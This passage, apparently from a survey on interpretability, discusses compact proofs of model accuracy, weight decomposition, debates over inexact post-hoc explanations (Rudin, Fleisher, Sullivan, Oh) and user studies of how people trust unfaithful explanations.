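A direction that varies little in familiar data can still be essential for new data. In the bracket models, the simplified lists seemed to keep coarse information, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth, but lose finer distinctions. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) gives an example from a simple network that had learned an easy property of its inputs and a hard one. The two strongest directions were enough for the network to identify the easy property perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard one stayed at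 chance until at least four were kept.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in four-layer models that complete computer code. They trained the models on Java and simplified one attention head at a time. Agreement with the original was lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but no lower on Java functions with deeper nesting than in training. The worst case was a head that seems to help copy names from earlier in the code. Simplifying it left 75% of the predictions of repeated words unchanged in Java, but as few as 61% in an unfamiliar language.

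### Turning an explanation into a proof

Testing on more inputs makes such surprises less likely, but it cannot rule them out on untested inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use explanations to prove how accurate a model is over all its inputs. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The models were right on 99.92% of inputs on average.

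A short explanation of these models is that they attend more to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so the largest number usually gets most of the attention.

A proof in this setting is a calculation on the model's weights, together with an argument that its result can never exceed the true accuracy. Gross and colleagues measure the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation:

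| Method of proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Treat attention, copying and the direct path separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder bound on some terms | 2 million | 34.9% |

The first method needs no understanding of the model, but it has to check all 16.8 million inputs. For a language model with 50,000 possible tokens, there would be 6 × 10¹⁸ inputs of only four tokens. The second method runs the separate calculations only for sequences with at most three different numbers and derives a guarantee for all the others. This makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. Shortening the proof by another factor of 16 lowers the guarantee by another 25 points.

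By the usual tests the explanation is almost perfect, so a guarantee of 70% does not mean that it is wrong on 30% of inputs. For example, the explanation implies that the order of the numbers hardly matters, and removing the part of the attention that depends on order leaves the accuracy at 99.9%. The guarantee is lower because it must hold even if everything the explanation omits combines in the worst possible way. A hundred omitted terms of size 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 0.1, but in the worst case they add up to 1. Gross and colleagues identify this build-up of unexplained errors as a key obstacle to short proofs.

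A comparison of 102 methods of proof found that the shorter ones required more understanding of the model. It also found suggestive evidence that more faithful explanations give better guarantees for proofs of the same length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats such proofs as a general test of explanations of a network's internal computation. A better explanation should allow a stronger guarantee or a shorter proof without making the other worse.

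### Dividing the weights instead of the activations

Autoencoders and transcoders leave an error because they only approximate the network's activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) instead splits the network's own weights into components. Each component is a complete set of weights, most of them close to zero if the method works well. Training pushes the components to add up to the original weights. It also favors simple components and using as few of them as possible for each input.

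If the components sum exactly to the original, together they behave just like it, so error arises only when one uses a few of them to explain a particular input. Suppose a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered over several layers. Ideally, one component would contain all those weights, and removing it would affect only the inputs for which the network uses that fact.

Braun and colleagues tested the method on three toy networks with known mechanisms and recovered those mechanisms with small errors. The method is difficult to scale up because a thousand components, stored in full, take a thousand times as much memory as the network, and because the results are sensitive to the training settings. Unlike the weight-sparse transformers described earlier, the method leaves the original model unchanged.

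*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) proposes choosing, among explanations of this kind, the least complex one that describes each part of a model to within a chosen tolerance. It argues that the combined descriptions must then reproduce the behaviour of the whole model. This is true if the tolerance is zero. Otherwise, small errors can build up from part to part, as they did across the layers in circuit tracing, so one would also have to measure the error of the combined description.

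## Arguments and user studies on the value of inexact explanations

Readable explanations of complex models usually contain some error. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such explanations are still worth having, and experiments have begun to test what people do with them. Complexity here means description length, and a model is complex if its full description is too long for a person to take in.

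### Rudin's argument

The best-known argument against relying on inexact explanations comes from Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. An explanation that matched a model on every input could replace it, so nobody would need the model.
2. A separate explanation of a model that people do need must therefore be wrong on some inputs.
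3. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. A user who can't tell which cases are wrong can't trust it on any of them.
4. Someone who can't trust the explanation can't trust the model either.
5. High-stakes decisions should therefore use models that people can read directly, because such models provide their own faithful explanations.

The claim that a perfect explanation could replace the model assumes that the explanation covers every input, which local explanations don't. Suppose a bank's model approves everyone with an income above $50,000 and no late payments. This rule is a perfect anchor because it explains the approvals it covers without error, but the bank still needs the model for everyone else. A set of such rules that covered every applicant could replace the model, but together they might be as long as the model. An explanation must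 be wrong somewhere only if it covers every input and is shorter than any exact description of the model, as in Rao's complexity gap theorem.

Exact translations don't fit the argument neatly either. A neural network with a million weights may compute a function that someone can write as a short list of rules, and those rules then explain it perfectly. Rudin answers that the original model was interpretable in that case. This makes the claim that explanations must be wrong true by definition, at least for models that are black boxes because they are too complicated for any human to comprehend, though Rudin also counts models that their owners keep secret. The recommendation still holds, since a bank that has found the rules can use them instead of the network. But the bank would have found them by analysing a finished network, so post-hoc explanation can lead to an interpretable model as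 well as substitute for one.

A user who has both a surrogate and the model's prediction can catch some of the errors in the remaining 10% of cases by comparing the two outputs and discarding the explanation if they differ. This check misses surrogates that match the model's output for the wrong reason, which Rudin considers the more important problem. Suppose a model uses only feature A, a surrogate uses only feature B, and the two features agree for 90% of people. The surrogate then agrees with the model 90% of the time but gives the wrong reason every time.

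Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. According to Rudin, COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race. Race correlates with age and criminal history, which such programs generally use, so a surrogate containing race could match many predictions without showing how COMPAS makes them. Rudin suggests calling such surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

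A poor explanation is not enough reason to distrust a model's predictions, because a bank can measure how often they come true without explaining any of them. But without a good explanation, the bank can't tell whether the predictions depend on factors it may lawfully use, or whether they will be accurate for new kinds of applicants.

Another argument for Rudin's recommendation doesn't depend on explanations being wrong. COMPAS requires more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of the forms will contain an error. Rudin reports that a three-rule model using only age and the number of past crimes is equally accurate, and only about 2% of its forms would contain an error. On other tasks, following the recommendation can mean using a much less accurate model, as the comparison by Molnar and colleagues showed.

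### Explanations as idealised models

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, accepts that surrogates work differently from the models they explain and sometimes give different outputs, but argues that people can still learn much from them. Scientists learn a great deal from models that contain deliberate falsehoods, which philosophers call idealisations. The ideal gas law, for example, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas on the false assumption that its molecules do not interact. The van der Waals equation allows for these interactions and is more accurate, but it is harder to use.

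Fleisher lists three signs that a falsehood is a helpful idealisation and not just a mistake, and finds all of them in LIME. A helpful idealisation makes the subject simple enough to follow. It marks some factors as unimportant, as LIME does when it greys out parts of an image. It also directs attention to the pattern that interests the user. A loan applicant, for example, is more likely to be interested in the effect of a slightly higher income than in the effect of an enormous change.

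Leaving out a factor shows that it is unimportant less reliably in a LIME explanation than in the ideal gas law. Physicists know that molecules interact and that the law ignores this because it hardly matters at low pressure and high temperature. They also know roughly when the law stops working. An applicant whose explanation doesn't mention her savings can't tell whether they had no effect or LIME dropped them to stay within its length limit.

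Fleisher concludes only that there is no objection in principle to post-hoc explanations, and allows that successful uses may be rare at present, since different methods often disagree. Fleisher also doesn't defend giving false reasons for a refusal. If a bank tells an applicant that her income was too low, Fleisher argues, her low income must have driven the decision, or the bank has failed to respect her right to an explanation.

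In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) examines what separates a helpful simplification from a misleading one. Sullivan's misleading example is a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computing, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spreads only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travels much further. This put a disproportionate share of the blame on farms, and the modellers later dropped the assumption. The gas law is also false, but under the right conditions it distorts only things that make no real difference to the result.

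Sullivan turns this standard into possible tests for explanations. One test requires the surrogate to give the same output as the model on every input. Another removes the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant and requires the decision to stay the same. One can relax either test by requiring it to hold only with a stated probability.

LIME and SHAP fail the strict test of matching outputs. In a 2019 comparison that Sullivan cites, even the best method agreed with the model in only about 85% of cases. Sullivan knows of no experiment that captures the removal test. But if removing a feature means letting it take any value, the test is whether the remaining features determine the decision. Barceló and colleagues proved that this is hard to determine for neural networks, though random sampling is enough for the relaxed version. Sullivan thinks the relaxed version may be good enough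 for debugging, but not for a person who wants the actual reason for a decision rather than the most probable one.

Which distortions are acceptable also depends on what an explanation is for. Recourse advice, which tells people how to get a different decision, may leave out the main reason a bank refused a loan if nobody can change that reason, provided the bank presents the advice as advice and not as the reason for the refusal. But the advice must account for how features depend on each other. For example, an applicant may be unable to pay off a debt while keeping the same savings.

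Sullivan suggests combining several explanation methods, since one may reveal what another misses. In one experiment, attacks designed to fool LIME did not work on SHAP. But when explanations conflict, someone has to decide how to weigh them, and receiving several can confuse people. Sullivan therefore thinks combining methods may be useful only to engineers who audit models.

### Learning about the world from a model

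Scientists often explain a model to learn about the thing it predicts rather than the model itself. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, defends this practice provided that users know where an explanation is inaccurate and test what it suggests. Oh calls truth within such acknowledged limits "bounded factivity".

Replying to Rudin, Oh also argues that an interpretable model only approximates the world, so accepting it despite its errors is much like accepting an explanation that only approximates a model. This comparison leaves out which model makes the decision. If a bank uses a short rule, the rule may predict repayment poorly, but it is an exact account of why the bank refused someone. A surrogate does not give an exact account, because a different model made the decision.

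Oh's main example is a study of type 2 diabetes in which Klein and colleagues trained models on images of pancreas tissue. Researchers have traditionally studied the β-cells, which produce insulin, but the best model focused on other hormone-producing cells and on nerve structures. The explanations also led the team to examine nearby fat cells. They found that fat cells were significantly closer to the clusters of hormone-producing cells in people with diabetes, after controlling for age, sex and body mass index.

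The finding about fat cells is based on those measurements, which would be evidence about the disease even if the explanation had been wrong about the model. Oh acknowledges relying on a single case study and having no measurable standard for how well users must know an explanation's limits.

In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) explain why outside evidence is necessary. They distinguish the link between a model and the world from the link between an explanation and the model. Researchers check the first by comparing the model's predictions with real outcomes, and the second by measuring the explanation's faithfulness. Neither check shows that the model arrives at its predictions in the same way the world produces the outcomes.

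In one of their examples, networks learned to detect a viral lung infection from chest X-rays. Explanations showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that label the left and right sides of an image, and swapping these markers between images confirmed this. The markers predicted the diagnosis only because the positive and negative X-rays came from different sources. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance. The explanations were faithful, but people needed to know about radiology and where the images came from to recognise that the markers were irrelevant.

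Testing at more hospitals would not expose every shortcut of this kind. Suppose that sick patients lie in a different position from healthy ones at every hospital. A model that detects the position and a model that detects the disease would then make the same predictions on all available images. To tell the two models apart, someone would have to create new images, such as X-rays of sick and healthy patients in the same position.

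Oh and Jin conclude that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly accurate model can't establish on its own how a phenomenon works, because two models can make identical predictions in different ways. An explanation supported by outside evidence can supply a hypothesis worth testing. In the loan example, an applicant can learn from a faithful explanation why the model refused her, but not what would make her less likely to default.

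### How people respond to unfaithful explanations

Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, tested whether people take an explanation's faithfulness into account when they know how faithful it is. They built on local function approximation from Han's earlier paper to define an F-score, the share of perturbed copies of an input on which the surrogate's output matches or nearly matches the model's.

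The participants were 22 computer science students and 22 doctors. The researchers taught only the students what to look for when distinguishing male from female monarch butterflies, which made them the experts on that task. The doctors were the experts on a second task, distinguishing pneumonia from a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. A third task, distinguishing two butterfly species, was a control, and the researchers taught it to both groups.

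Each explanation was a highlighted region of the image and an F-score. The region was either relevant or irrelevant to the task, and the score was either very high (such as 0.95) or very low (such as 0.05). Participants rated each model from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend). The researchers invented the models and explanations, and told participants that every model was 97% accurate. The table shows how much the average rating rose with each change in the explanation. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

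| Change in the explanation | Butterfly sex, doctors (laypeople) | Butterfly sex, students (experts) | X-rays, students (laypeople) | X-rays, doctors (experts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant to relevant region, high F-score | −0.1 | 1.5* | 0.23 | 1.81* |
| Irrelevant to relevant region, low F-score | 0.25 | 1.05* | 0 | 1.11* |
| Low to high F-score, relevant region | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.82 |
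| Low to high F-score, irrelevant region | 0.8* | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

Han and colleagues conclude that experts base their trust on whether an explanation fits their knowledge, while laypeople base theirs on its faithfulness. The evidence about experts is strong, but only one of the four tests of faithfulness among laypeople was significant. (The paper gives the threshold for significance as 0.0001. Dividing 0.05 by the 36 tests gives about 0.0014, which is the threshold that the asterisks fit.)

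The doctors were right to consider the region when the F-score was high, because a faithful explanation that highlights an irrelevant part of an X-ray is a good reason to reject a model. But when the score was about 0.05, the region revealed almost nothing about the model, and the doctors still rated models with a relevant region 1.11 points higher. One doctor wrote that the heat maps were "more important than any F value stats". Still, the doctors may not have ignored the score completely. When the region was relevant, a high score raised their ratings by 0.82 points, compared with 0.32 for the students, although the doctors' increase narrowly missed statistical significance.

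Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested people's understanding of a model rather than their trust in it. They measured how well 200 people could predict a simulated AI's decisions from explanations of varying accuracy. The AI sorted time series, which participants saw as line charts, into two classes based on one part of each chart. The explanation highlighted a region of each chart that overlapped with the part the AI used by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the participant's group. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted 20 more decisions without feedback.

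They predicted less accurately at 70% overlap than at 100%, but no worse at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Small errors may be harmless, or the groups of about 50 people may have been too small to detect any harm. Even with fully correct explanations, only some participants did well above chance, and less accurate explanations reduced their number rather than making everyone slightly worse. If small errors are harmless, Rudin's objection to explanations that are right 90% of the time is too strict for people who want a general idea of how a model behaves. However, Rudin's figure refers to agreement between outputs, while the study measured overlap between regions.

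Clearly wrong explanations also affect people's own decisions. Baer and colleagues review three experiments in which participants classified birds, classified architectural styles or solved logic puzzles with an AI's help. Incorrect explanations made people less accurate in all three. In the architecture experiment, they also did worse afterwards, working without the AI. None of the experiments varied the degree of error, so they don't show how large an error must be to do harm.

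### Whether people notice errors, and whether telling them helps

People seem to be poor judges of whether an explanation has helped them. In the line-chart experiment, participants' ratings of their own understanding matched their accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct. Some participants predicted the AI's decisions well but described the wrong pattern when the researchers asked what it had used.

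Explanations can also make people less critical of a model's mistakes. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants answered questions with a language model's help. Adding an explanation raised their accuracy from 67.2% to 78.2% when the model's answer was right, but lowered it to 17.2% when the answer was wrong. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations also made people rely more on an AI, mostly when its predictions were wrong, so their decisions were no more accurate overall.

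In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants who had seen an AI's answer became more confident, but not more accurate, after also seeing an explanation. They were right 49.8% of the time before the explanation and 48.8% after it. These three studies concern errors in the AI's answers, not in its explanations, and an explanation can faithfully describe how a model reached a wrong answer. Still, the studies are a reason not to judge an explanation by how confident it makes people.

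Telling people about errors might help, but the doctors' response to the F-score suggests that one overall number may not be enough. Cabrera et al. (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, instead told people which groups of inputs an AI tended to fail on. This could significantly improve the accuracy of people working with the AI, though often not because they corrected those failures. The more consistent effect was that they relied on the AI more for all the other inputs. By analogy, telling users where an explanation fails might be more useful than telling them its average error, because they would know when they could rely on it. It would also partly meet Oh's condition that users know where an explanation departs from the truth.

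Explaining an AI's uncertainty does not always change how confident people are in their decisions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports an experiment with 208 people. Average confidence was 5.78 out of 7 with an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, 5.70 with an explanation of its verdict and 5.78 with no explanation. How much people said they relied on the AI did not differ significantly either.

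### Which uses tolerate errors

An inexact explanation does the least harm when someone checks it before acting on it. A developer who suspects a fault in a model can test for it by running altered inputs through the model, as researchers did by swapping the markers on the X-rays. A wrong explanation then only wastes time. Rudin objects that the developer has to troubleshoot two models instead of one, so a poor enough explanation could waste more time than it saves.

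Explanations that miss a fault are more dangerous, because nothing prompts anyone to look further. MAPLE's explanations, for example, missed the race-related feature in the house-price network. Some failures may also be deliberate. Sullivan cites work in which researchers hid a classifier's most important feature from LIME and SHAP. An explanation that shows no discrimination is therefore weak evidence that a model is fair if it comes from a company with a reason to hide discrimination.

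Explanations used to contest decisions need to be more accurate than those used for debugging, because each one has to be right for the person who receives it. Suppose a bank refuses 10,000 people and 5% of its notices give the wrong main reason. A developer could still learn a lot about general patterns from these explanations. But 500 people would contest or try to correct the wrong thing, and most would have no way of finding out that the reason was wrong. The CFPB's accuracy requirement applies to each applicant, so high average accuracy doesn't satisfy it.

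Language models' explanations of their own answers can also be helpful on average but misleading in individual cases. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that such explanations generally helped other language models predict the behavior of the model that gave them. But about 7% of the explanations from frontier models, and about 15% of those from two small models, were so misleading that every predicting model got the answer wrong.

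A bank can check recourse advice before sending it. If a surrogate suggests that paying off $2,000 of debt would be enough for approval, the bank can run the changed application through the model. The surrogate then only has to find good candidates, and its errors do little harm as long as the bank discards advice that fails the check. The check does not show whether the applicant can pay off the debt without using up her savings, or whether the bank will still be using the same model when she returns. A single run of the model also cannot confirm the main reason for a refusal, because that depends on the choice of reference applicant and on how one divides interaction effects among the features.
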